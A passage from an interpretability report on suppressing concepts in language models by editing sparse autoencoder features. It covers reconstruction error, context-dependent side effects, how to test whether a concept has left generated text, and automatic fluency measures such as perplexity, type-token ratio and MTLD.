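The true vector is $(5.2,4.1)$, so the reconstruction error is $(0.2,0.1)$. At another token, the character is just as angry but polite, so the swearing feature is inactive. Everything else is the same, and the vector is $(3.2,4.1)$.

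| Operation on the swearing feature | Swearing token | Polite token |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (5.2, 4.1) | (3.2, 4.1) |
| Zero ablation | (3.2, 4.1) | (3.2, 4.1) |
| Clamping to −2 at every token | (1.2, 4.1) | (1.2, 4.1) |
| Clamping to −2 only where active | (1.2, 4.1) | (3.2, 4.1) |
| Constant subtraction of 4 | (1.2, 4.1) | (−0.8, 4.1) |
| Conditional subtraction of 4 per token | (1.2, 4.1) | (3.2, 4.1) |
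| Projection | (0, 4.1) | (0, 4.1) |

Zero ablation removes the swearing feature's contribution, making the swearing token's vector identical to the polite token's. The vector's extent along the swearing direction falls from 5.2 to 3.2, of which 3 comes from the anger feature and 0.2 from the reconstruction error. A later layer that responds to this direction would still receive more than half of the original signal, which may be one reason why zeroing often has little effect.

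Projection removes this remainder, but most of it belonged to the anger feature, whose contribution shrinks from $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$ at both tokens. Constant subtraction pushes the polite token's component along the swearing direction below zero, to −0.8. It can also remove too little. If the swearing feature had an activation of 10, subtracting 4 would leave 6.

Every edit to the swearing feature also changes how far the vector extends along the anger direction. For the swearing token, this falls from 6.4 to 5.2 after zeroing, 4.0 after clamping and 3.28 after projection. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study this kind of interference. In their mathematical model, the part of the error that comes from changing feature $i$ by $\delta$ has a bound proportional to

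$$\delta^2\sum_{k\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_k)^2$$

The bound rises with the square of the edit's size, and it is zero only if the edited direction is at right angles to all the others. That can't be true of every feature at once, because an SAE has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Miller and colleagues therefore trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B around it. In one test, they replaced a feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model still solved the same word problem correctly, now about "Aquaman". This approach reduces interference but requires retraining the language model, and the test replaced a feature rather than removing it.

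### Keeping the reconstruction error

The most obvious way to zero a feature is to encode the vector, set $z_i$ to zero, decode the result and pass it on. For the swearing token, this changes the vector by $(-2.2,-0.1)$, to $(3,4)$. Removing the feature alone would change it by $(-2,0)$, to $(3.2,4.1)$. The extra change occurs because the procedure also discards the reconstruction error.

In real SAEs the missing part can be much larger. Templeton and colleagues say that their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. If an experiment discards the unexplained part at every token and the text gets worse, that loss may be the cause, even if removing the feature was harmless.

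Losing the error measurably changes the model's predictions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that replacing the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities significantly more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. Most of this difference disappeared when the random directions followed the natural variation of the activations, though the result depended on the layer.

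The usual solution is to save the error, $e=x-\hat x(z)$, and add it back after the edit. With $z'$ for the edited activations,

$$x'=\hat x(z')+e=x+\hat x(z')-\hat x(z)=x-z_i\,d_i$$

The offset and all the other features cancel, leaving the zero-ablation formula from the table. Code that subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the model's vector therefore keeps the error automatically. Templeton and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keep the error. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does the same with an image model, adding only the change due to the chosen feature so that reconstruction error doesn't mix with the edit.

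Another solution is to discard the error in both runs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a baseline that passes through the SAE with no feature suppressed, so the difference between the baseline and the edited run is due to the feature alone. This works well for measuring what a feature does, but the missing error degrades both runs. To judge how well a model writes after a removal, it is better to keep the error and compare the result with the untouched model, although any trace of the concept in the error then stays too, like the 0.2 in the example.

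Scaling can also cause mistakes. Li's SAEs work on activations after subtracting their mean and dividing by a scale factor, so a feature contributes $z_i d_i$ times that factor to the model's own vector. Code that leaves out the factor removes the wrong amount. Some SAEs also have decoder directions whose length is not 1. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation leaves the contribution unchanged, so zero ablation isn't affected, but a clamp to −2 becomes twice as strong. Running the removal code with an empty list of features is a simple check. If the code keeps the error correctly, the output should match the unedited model's, apart from rounding.

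### What happens after the edited layer

The researcher knows exactly how the edit changes the vector at that layer, but later layers transform the change before it reaches the output. Attention may draw on different earlier tokens, other components may respond more or less strongly, and the final normalization rescales the whole vector. The same edit can therefore have different effects in different texts.

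Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these effects vary. They used Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE at layer 12, each with about 65,000 features: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They ran the model on the SAE's full reconstruction, ran it again with the feature zeroed, and compared the scores for every possible next token. If $\phi$ is the rest of the model up to those scores, the effect in context $c$ is

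$$\Delta^{(c)}=\phi\big(\hat x^{(c)}_{\text{feature zeroed}}\big)-\phi\big(\hat x^{(c)}\big)$$

They divided each effect by its length to get a direction $v$, and then averaged the similarity between all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}v_p\cdot v_q$$

$C$ is 1 when zeroing the feature shifts the token scores in the same direction every time, and near 0 when the effects have little in common on average. Hoang and colleagues counted a feature as having one shared direction if $C$ was at least 0.80. They also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions.

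Most of the features came from a test of factual knowledge, in which the model completes sentences such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". Hoang and colleagues expected these features to be relatively stable, because they relate to facts that don't change. The table covers the features with enough usable contexts.

| SAE type | Features tested | One shared direction | A looser pattern | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
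|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features, about 0.2 per cent, had one shared direction. The looser patterns covered 14 per cent of the ReLU features and 37 per cent of the TopK features.

Hoang and colleagues also studied features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 such cases (a feature counts once for each task it was selected for), the effects shared one direction in three and followed a looser pattern in another three. The features still affected performance. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label went with which trigger words. Zeroing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while zeroing equally many similarly active features left it at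 93.6 per cent on average. The effects probably scatter because the right output changes with the context. A feature that helps with copying must raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Removing such a feature by mistake could damage a different word in every sentence, which would be hard to notice from a list of the words it affects.

These figures don't show that removing a feature affects its concept at random. The measure covers the scores of all the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so a feature could fail the test because other scores changed in different ways, even if zeroing it lowered the score of "France" every time as intended. The cut-off is also strict, since effects with an average similarity of 0.7 still mostly agree. Hoang and colleagues used short, structured prompts at one layer of one small model, and measured only the next token.

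The results suggest that the effect of removing a feature depends on the context, so a researcher cannot work it out once and assume it applies everywhere. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence, shift the scores of related languages in another, and change the grammar in a third. Each new token changes the context, so the side effects can change within a single answer. A list of the words that a decoder direction favours is therefore a poor guide to the text that the model will write without the feature.

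The effect of removing a feature is easier to predict for each prompt separately. The gradient method of Guo and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of most zero-ablation effects because it used the model's sensitivity in each prompt. Averaging activations and sensitivities across prompts before multiplying them loses this information. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 in one prompt and 0 in another, and the output's sensitivity to its direction is 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Zeroing the feature lowers the output by about 1 in the first prompt and by nothing in the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying the average activation of 5 by the average sensitivity of 0.2 gives 1, which is twice the true figure.

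The effect of a removal can also depend on the training run that produced the SAE. Li trained SAEs on the same image-model activations from different random seeds and paired the features whose directions were most similar. Li zeroed each feature in a pair and compared how the image model's output changed, counting a match if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of the pairs matched, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Nobody has shown that the same range applies to language models, but anyone who retrains an SAE should test the removal again, even if the new SAE has a feature with almost the same direction.

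## Testing whether the concept has left the text

The effect of removing a feature varies with the context, so researchers have to generate text with and without the removal and check both sets for the concept. If the concept appears in a share $r_0$ of the normal texts and a share $r_1$ of the edited ones, the suppression is

$$1-\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer feature from Gemma-2-2B-it, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, a relative drop of 37 per cent. This result depends on the test used to decide whether an answer contains a disclaimer.

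### Counting words and patterns

The easiest test to run searches each text for a list of words or phrases. For disclaimers, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used ten patterns, including "as an AI" and "language model". Anyone can rerun such a test and see why it flagged a text, but it finds only the wordings on the list. One of Gemma's edited answers included the phrase "our ability to generate human-like text", which plainly still presents the speaker as an AI but contains neither of those patterns. The share of answers in this collective voice rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent.

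A word list can also flag text for the wrong reason. After a strong subtraction of Qwen3-1.7B's disclaimer feature, 8 of 96 answers still contained a word from the list of philosophical vocabulary, but most of them repeated a word from the question, such as "Can you feel emotions?". The result also depends on which words are listed. The list had eight nouns, and adding "nature" and "universe" would have raised the share of unedited answers that counted as philosophical from 81.7 to 88.8 per cent. The test counted only nouns, so it included "consciousness" but missed "conscious".

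### Classifiers and embedding similarity

A classifier trained on labelled examples estimates how likely a text is to contain the concept. It can detect wordings that are missing from a keyword list, which is why experiments on toxicity usually rely on one. It is less reliable on text that differs from its training examples, and removing a feature can produce such text.

Even in unedited text, a classifier may not detect the concept to be removed. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, asked Gemma 3 4B to translate English into Kashmiri and identified the output language with fastText, a small, widely used classifier. It labelled 91.8 per cent of the outputs as Hindi. The label alone doesn't show whether Gemma wrote Hindi or fastText mislabelled Kashmiri. Either way, an experiment on removing Kashmiri would have had almost nothing to measure. For closely related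 languages, Qian and Scherrer counted letters used in only one of the languages, such as the Norwegian "ø" and the Swedish "ö", because classifiers can be unreliable on short texts.

Embedding similarity needs neither a list nor labelled examples. An embedding model $E$ turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The test compares the text $t$ with the concept's name $c$:

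$$s(t,c)=\frac{E(t)\cdot E(c)}{\lVert E(t)\rVert\,\lVert E(c)\rVert}$$

The weakness of this test is that a concept's name describes the concept but isn't an example of it. "She asked him to stop using profanity" contains no swear word but may well score higher for "profanity" than "You damned idiot!" does. A long text is also represented by only one vector, which a single swear word on a page hardly changes. The test is particularly bad at detecting which language a text is in, since multilingual embedding models typically map a sentence and its translation to nearly the same vector.

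### Asking a judge model

A judge model rates the text against written criteria. It can recognise a reworded concept, and it can distinguish using a slur from discussing one if the criteria include that distinction. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes a harassment scale on which 5 means no harassment and 0 means threats or calls to harass someone. Generic profanity aimed at nobody scores 4. The scale is sensible for harassment, but a model that swore in every sentence could still score 4.

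Some judges compare the edited text with the unedited text. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated from 1 to 5 whether the two texts related to the concept differently. A 3 meant no difference, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. Such a score can show that an edit had an effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept is left.

Judges also refuse to assess some texts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 4 per cent of the texts it was given to check for a concept, and that a newer model, Sonnet 5.5, judged those instead. Leaving out the refused texts could bias the result. Suppose that 10 of 100 texts contain slurs and the judge refuses the worst four. The measured rate is then 6 in 96, or about 6 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

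### Multiple-choice questions

Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to test whether they have removed a model's knowledge of a subject. Farrell and colleagues used the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. In a common scoring method, which Qian and Scherrer also used for reading comprehension, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, so the model never writes a sentence.

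The score therefore depends on one token, which a small edit can change, whereas a written answer takes hundreds of tokens. Qian and Scherrer tested Gemma 3 4B on a set of questions it mostly got wrong. For each question, they replaced a single vector, at layer 17 and the last token of the prompt, with the vector from the same question in a language where the model answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

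In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on both answering questions and writing text. Their method fine-tunes a model until the SAE features for hazardous biology are nearly inactive. They compared it with ELM, which fine-tunes the model to treat the hazardous topic like a harmless one. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the written answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they covered the concept in the prompt.

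| Model | Version | Accuracy on hazardous biology (%) | Concept score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9 | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.4 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3 | 1.78 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7 | 1.63 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.8 | 1.20 | 0.14 |

After CRISP, Llama did little better on the questions than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it still wrote about infections and genetics when asked. Ashuach and colleagues wanted this outcome and count a high concept score as a success, because a model without hazardous knowledge should still be able to discuss biology. But the accuracy would have badly misled someone who wanted the subject out of the text. Neither the accuracy nor the concept score measures whether the written answers contain hazardous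 details, and checking that would take a judge with a rubric for those details.

ELM has the lowest accuracy on Gemma, so it would be the best method there judged by the questions alone. But its fluency score of 0.14 means most of its writing was barely usable.

### How broken text passes as a success

All these tests check for signs of a concept, so nonsense usually passes them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened, rather than removed, a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "metaphysical questions". At the highest strength they tried, only 1.4 per cent of outputs contained the philosophical vocabulary, but 88.9 per cent were repeated words or jumbled tokens. Judged by word count alone, the concept would seem to have been removed.

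An invented example shows how large the error can be. Before a removal, 50 of 100 texts contain the concept. Afterwards, 60 texts are garbled, and 20 of the 40 readable ones contain the concept. The share of all 100 texts that contain the concept has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, so the formula gives a suppression of 60 per cent. Among the readable texts, the rate is still 50 per cent. Looking only at readable texts can also mislead, because the removal may have garbled the ones that would have contained the concept. It is safer to report all three groups, which here are 20 readable texts without the concept, 20 readable texts with it, and 60 garbled texts.

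### Language as a test case

Language is a good concept for studying what feature removal does. Telling whether a text is in French is much easier than telling whether it is toxic, and researchers can use translations to change the language without changing the meaning.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 sentences, each in ten languages, through two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated each feature's contrast score for each language, using the translations into the other nine as the retain text, so a difference in topic can't explain a high score. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. These features respond to context as well as to individual words. After a Spanish opening, the Spanish features became more active on a French or Korean noun.

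Deng and colleagues then projected out the top two features for a language, one layer at a time, and measured the model's loss on existing text. The loss rose much more in the target language than in the others, though the size of the increase varied widely between layers. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. The loss on Japanese text hardly changed in any layer. The loss on Spanish text rose in some layers, in six of them because the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

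*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of a language-specific feature. The feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples in one language, and every other language had to activate it less than half as often. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B qualified across 15 languages. When Andrylie and colleagues subtracted all of a language's features together, at a fifth of their maximum activation, perplexity rose mainly in that language. English was an exception, perhaps because it dominates the training data and so has more finely divided features.

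Like the TOFU experiment, both studies measured only how well the model predicts existing text, so the model might still write French when asked. To see what a model writes, Andrylie and colleagues strengthened the features and generated 100 texts per setting without a prompt. They used a judge model to rate language change and coherence separately. Stronger settings produced the target language more often, but also produced more incoherent text. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), however, reports that changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched the output from English to another language with up to 90 per cent success, as measured by fastText, and largely preserved the meaning.

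*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, removed a language from the text, whereas the two experiments above added one. It ablated a single French feature in Gemma 3, then tested whether the model could still produce, understand and translate French. The ablation suppressed the model's production of French, but the model still understood it. Its score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects, held up.

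The comprehension result is the most informative. MMLU can rule out general damage but doesn't test French. The table shows the results to expect on other tasks under each explanation for the missing French output.

| Task | Only French output is suppressed | Knowledge of French is gone | The model is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a French paragraph | Not in French | Not in French | Nonsense |
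| Answer in English about a French passage | Correct | Wrong | Nonsense |
| Translate French into English | Correct | Wrong | Nonsense |
| Answer in English about an English passage | Correct | Correct | Nonsense |

A test that only checks for French in the first task gives the same result in all three columns.

Other languages may be harder to remove than the example of one French feature suggests. *Multilingual steering by design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls control of language through SAEs unreliable, because most SAEs are trained only on English text and researchers choose the layer by rule of thumb.

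### Where a model chooses its language

Qian and Scherrer's main experiment suggests why production and comprehension can differ. They collected sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual vector at the last token of the good prompt into the bad prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a different sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, it can't come from the sentence's content.

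At layers 15 and 16 of 34, copying either the vector from the right sentence or the control vector switched the output into English. From layer 17, the vector from the right sentence worked better than the control, so content had begun to matter. The model chose between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, later, at about layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths. Language and content are therefore at least partly separate in these models, and an edit can affect one without the other.

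The experiment also produced a result that seems to contradict the French one. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch Gemma into English by zeroing the current language's SAE features, adding English ones, or both. At most 5 per cent of the outputs were in English, no more than without an edit, while copying the whole vector produced English in 76 to 97 per cent. This may be partly because the SAE represents the switch poorly. At layer 15, the directions of the top 50 features captured only 48 per cent of the squared length of the direction that causes the switch, compared with 80 per cent at layer 13.

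The position of the edit probably also matters. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token of the prompt, so attention could still bring in information about the language from the other tokens. Removing a feature at every token has many more chances to work. Stopping a model from writing French may also be easier than making it write in another specific language.

### What a model says and what it knows

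*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* concludes that SAE interventions bias a model's output but do not change its knowledge. In one sense this is true of any edit made while the model runs, because the weights stay the same and the knowledge returns when the edit stops. The more interesting claim is that the model can still use the knowledge while the edit is running.

Work on other methods suggests that knowledge can remain in a model that seems to have forgotten it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* studied models fine-tuned to forget certain facts. The early layers, which the languages share, had hardly changed, and adding one steering direction recovered 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 per cent in a Gemma model. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that many models could still tell supposedly forgotten categories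 apart internally, and that the failure arose in the link to the final classification step. If retraining the weights often leaves the knowledge in place, a run-time edit to a few features is unlikely to remove it.

If an edit removed a concept from the model itself and not only from its text, the model would also fail, while the edit is active, at tasks that need the concept but don't require writing it. Removing French would have to damage comprehension of French and translation out of it, while leaving English tasks intact. Removing facts would have to work in every language and question format. The removal should also be hard to undo. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes testing this in image models by trying to restore the missing features inside the model, since the output can't show whether they are deleted or only suppressed.

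Farrell and colleagues' results on biology are a partial counterexample. Clamping biology features made the model get some multiple-choice questions wrong, even though choosing the letter B doesn't require it to write anything about viruses. The edit must therefore have done more than keep certain words out of the output. It could have blocked the model's recall of the facts or its understanding of the question, and accuracy alone can't show which. Either way, the model couldn't use the knowledge on those questions while the clamp was on.

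How thoroughly an intervention removes knowledge probably depends on the layer where it is applied. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions in late layers left the target knowledge accessible, while those in early layers erased it but ruined the model's other languages. Its method intervenes in the layers between them, where the representations depend least on language, and reportedly erases the knowledge without that damage. A smaller project, *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, made Gemma-2-2B much worse at questions about Harry Potter by ablating one feature in the last layer. An ablation there can affect almost nothing except the conversion into token probabilities, so the earlier layers must have processed the question exactly as before.

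Language may also be an unusually easy case for the claim, since many people can read French but not write it. The main evidence that a model contains a single fact, such as the temperature a reaction needs, is that it can output the fact or act on it. The French result is good evidence that removing a feature can leave understanding intact, but it doesn't settle what happens to facts.

For many uses, keeping a concept out of the model's output is enough, and sometimes it is better than erasing the model's knowledge of it. A helpdesk that answers only in English still benefits from a model that can read a complaint in French. Goyal and colleagues wanted a model that avoids slurs but can explain their harm, which requires knowing about them. Whether the knowledge remains matters when the model can act on a concept without naming it. After its gender features are removed, a model that ranks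 job applications might never mention gender and still rank by it, and no test of its written explanations would reveal this.

Testing matters most when someone is trying to extract the removed knowledge. A user could ask in another language, or ask a multiple-choice question instead of requesting an explanation. Ashuach and colleagues note that anyone who has the model's weights can more easily run it without the edit. They changed the weights themselves for this reason, but the recovery rates in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* suggest that this may not prevent extraction either.

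## Measuring fluency and coherence automatically

A removal experiment can produce more text than anyone has time to read, so researchers usually start with measures a program can compute. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, generated 12,000 answers just to screen 50 features. Each measure tracks something that tends to change when the writing gets worse, but none directly tests whether a text is natural or makes sense.

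| Measure | What it uses | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under an outside model | The probabilities another language model gives the tokens | Fluency |
| Average surprise under the unmodified model | The same, from the model before the edit | Fluency, mixed with changes in content |
| Loop and length detectors | Runs of one word or character, very short outputs | Severe loss of fluency |
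| Repeated word sequences | Phrases that recur within a text | Fluency, and coherence when a text goes in circles |
| Type-token ratio | How many of the words are different | Fluency |
| Similarity between prompt and output | Embeddings of both | Coherence, in the sense of keeping to the task |
| Similarity between outputs | Embeddings of answers to different prompts | Monotony across texts |
| Shift in parts of speech | The shares of nouns, verbs and so on | Style, and sometimes fluency |

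### Perplexity under an outside model

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text $y$ of $n$ tokens and a model that gives each token the probability $q$,

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

If a text consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, the same as if both had a probability of 0.1. Garbled text contains many improbable tokens, so its perplexity is usually high.

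An edit changes the edited model's probabilities in unknown ways, so a different model has to supply $q$. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo2-13B to score text from Qwen and SmolLM models. The outside model should also come from a different family. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 Small assigned a perplexity of 21.1 to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself and about 24.4 to text from two larger GPT-2 models. OPT-2.7B, an unrelated model, ranked the three in the opposite order and assigned the lowest perplexity to the largest model's text.

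The main weakness of perplexity is that repetitive text is also predictable, so it gets a low perplexity. He et al. took Wikipedia paragraphs and added up to 30 copies of each paragraph's last four tokens. This made the text worse, but its average perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 21.8 to 8.1. They also strung together common four-word phrases, such as "in the middle of" and "as part of the", at random. Sequences drawn from the ten most common phrases had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. The last words of a familiar phrase are easy to predict even if the phrase has nothing to do with the one before it.

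Good writing can also have high perplexity. Among five example texts that Macocco and colleagues list, one that repeats "carrots are carrot" over and over has the lowest score, 4.29. A plain description of carrots as a source of vitamins scores 5.15, and a literary sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun scores 17.47. The grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has the highest score, 50.31. The question is unusual, and its shortness leaves the outside model little context for predicting each word. An edit that makes answers shorter can therefore raise perplexity without making them less fluent. Perplexity also depends on the prompts. Goyal and colleagues decided against using it because their prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text, which can have unusually high perplexity to begin with.

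Averaging over tokens hides isolated errors. Suppose a 200-token soup recipe has an average surprise of 2, which is a perplexity of 7.4. If the recipe calls for engine oil and the surprise at "engine" is 12 instead of 2, the perplexity rises only to 7.8. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result about copying strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies one very long string correctly and confidently, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

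Perplexity still provides some information about coherence. It passed a test that some other measures failed, in which He and colleagues swapped sentences within a paragraph. To detect a jump in topic, the researcher has to give the outside model the prompt as context and average over the output only. In the heron example, "Herons" would then be very unlikely after Marta's horn, but the words after it would be predictable again.

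### Average surprise under the unmodified model

Instead of an outside model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the same model with the edit switched off. They ran it on each prompt and edited answer and averaged the surprise over the answer's tokens:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{unmodified}}(y_t\mid \text{prompt},y_{<t})$$

This is the logarithm of a perplexity, so it also scores repetitive text too well. Successfully removing a concept raises the score, and so worsens it, because the unmodified model gives a high probability to that concept. Suppose that after "You" the unmodified model gives "damned" a probability of 0.4 and "careless" a probability of 0.01. The surprise is 0.9 for "damned" and 4.6 for "careless", although both make good sentences.

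Average surprise caught some damage that simpler measures missed. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from Qwen3-1.7B together, at a strength of 500 each, it rose from 0.32 to 1.41, while a detector for loops and very short answers flagged only 4.2 per cent of the texts. At a strength of 1,000, average surprise fell to 1.04 but the share of flagged texts rose to 30.6 per cent, so someone comparing the two strengths by surprise alone would have picked the more damaging one.

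They conclude that this measure "runs backwards" as a test of coherence. In their screen of 50 features, a setting passed if its surprise was less than twice the normal level. One feature passed at 1.3 times the normal level, although strengthening it produced strings of single words separated by commas. This clearly shows that broken text can pass. The disclaimer feature failed at the setting where the model switched to its contemplative voice, with surprise at 6.8 times the normal level. This is weaker evidence that good text fails, because only 12 of the 96 contemplative answers were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary.

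### Loops, repeated phrases and vocabulary

Because repetition lowers both of these scores, researchers also need to measure repetition itself. The simplest tools are fixed rules. The detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen audited flags a text if any of these is true:

- it has fewer than 20 characters;
- one word occurs at least six times in a row;
- one character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

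These rules detect a repeated word, as in "Since Since Since", once the run is long enough. They miss repeated phrases, and the second rule also misses repeated words separated by commas.

Counting repeated sequences catches more. *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024) gives the usual formula, in which an n-gram is any sequence of $n$ consecutive words or tokens:

$$\text{Rep-}n=100\times\Big(1-\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}\Big)$$

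In the repetition test of He and colleagues, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.7 to 37.8 per cent while perplexity fell. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a stricter test, counting a text as intact only if no five-word sequence occurred twice and its type-token ratio was above 0.60. This test is often too strict for recipes and instructions, since lists naturally repeat phrases. Longer texts also have more chances to repeat a five-word sequence.

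The type-token ratio is even simpler:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

One of the steered models in the experiments of Macocco and colleagues got stuck on the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The sentence has ten words but only six different ones (if, you, are, a, carrot, then), so its ratio is 0.6. Written twice, it has 20 words and still only six different ones, so the ratio falls to 0.3. Here it is next to three of the continuations about Marta from the start of this report, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

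| Text | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Repeated five-word sequences | Flagged as a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, polite | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0% | No |
| Marta, then herons | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0% | No |
| Marta, garbled | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0% | No |
| Carrot sentence, once | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0% | No |
| Carrot sentence, twice | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 37.5% | No |

The loop detector flags none of them, because no word occurs six times in a row. Perplexity would also miss the repeated carrot sentence, because the second copy is easy to predict from the first. The type-token ratio does fall when the sentence is repeated, but it gives the heron text the same perfect score as the polite answer and rates the garbled text above a single, grammatical carrot sentence. The ratio depends only on which words occur, not on their order.

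### Correcting for length

The carrot example also shows that the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer. This happens in ordinary text too because, as *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) explains, a writer draws on a limited vocabulary, so new words become rarer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) extends the ratio to sequences of up to four words, on a scale where 4 means no repetition. A set of whole news articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. The same journalists wrote both, so length explains much of the difference.

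Shorter texts tend to score higher on vocabulary diversity, so removing a feature will appear to enrich a model's vocabulary if it makes the model stop early, and to impoverish it if it makes the model ramble. The simplest correction is to cut all the texts to the same length before counting. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calls this crude and impractical for public rankings, where every new entry could force a recalculation. That problem doesn't arise when comparing text from the edited and unedited models in a single experiment, but researchers should report how many texts were too short to include.

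Another option is MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. A program reads the text word by word until the type-token ratio falls below 0.72, notes the length of that stretch, and starts counting again. *PSI-Bench* (2026) runs this forwards and backwards and averages the two:

$$\text{MTLD}=\frac12\left(\frac{N}{F_{\text{fwd}}}+\frac{N}{F_{\text{bwd}}}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of words and each $F$ is the number of stretches. In the carrot text, the ratio first falls below 0.72 at the ninth word, then again every seven or nine words, however often the sentence repeats. The score therefore stays low and roughly constant as the text gets longer, while the plain ratio keeps falling. But MTLD is unstable for texts of fewer than about 100 tokens, so it would not have been useful for the 20-token continuations of Goyal and colleagues.

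### Measures closer to coherence

All the counts so far would give the herons a good score. To catch them automatically, a measure has to compare the output with something else, and the prompt is the obvious choice. With an embedding model $E$, as in the tests for concepts, the prompt similarity over $N$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(\text{prompt}_i),E(y_i)\big)$$

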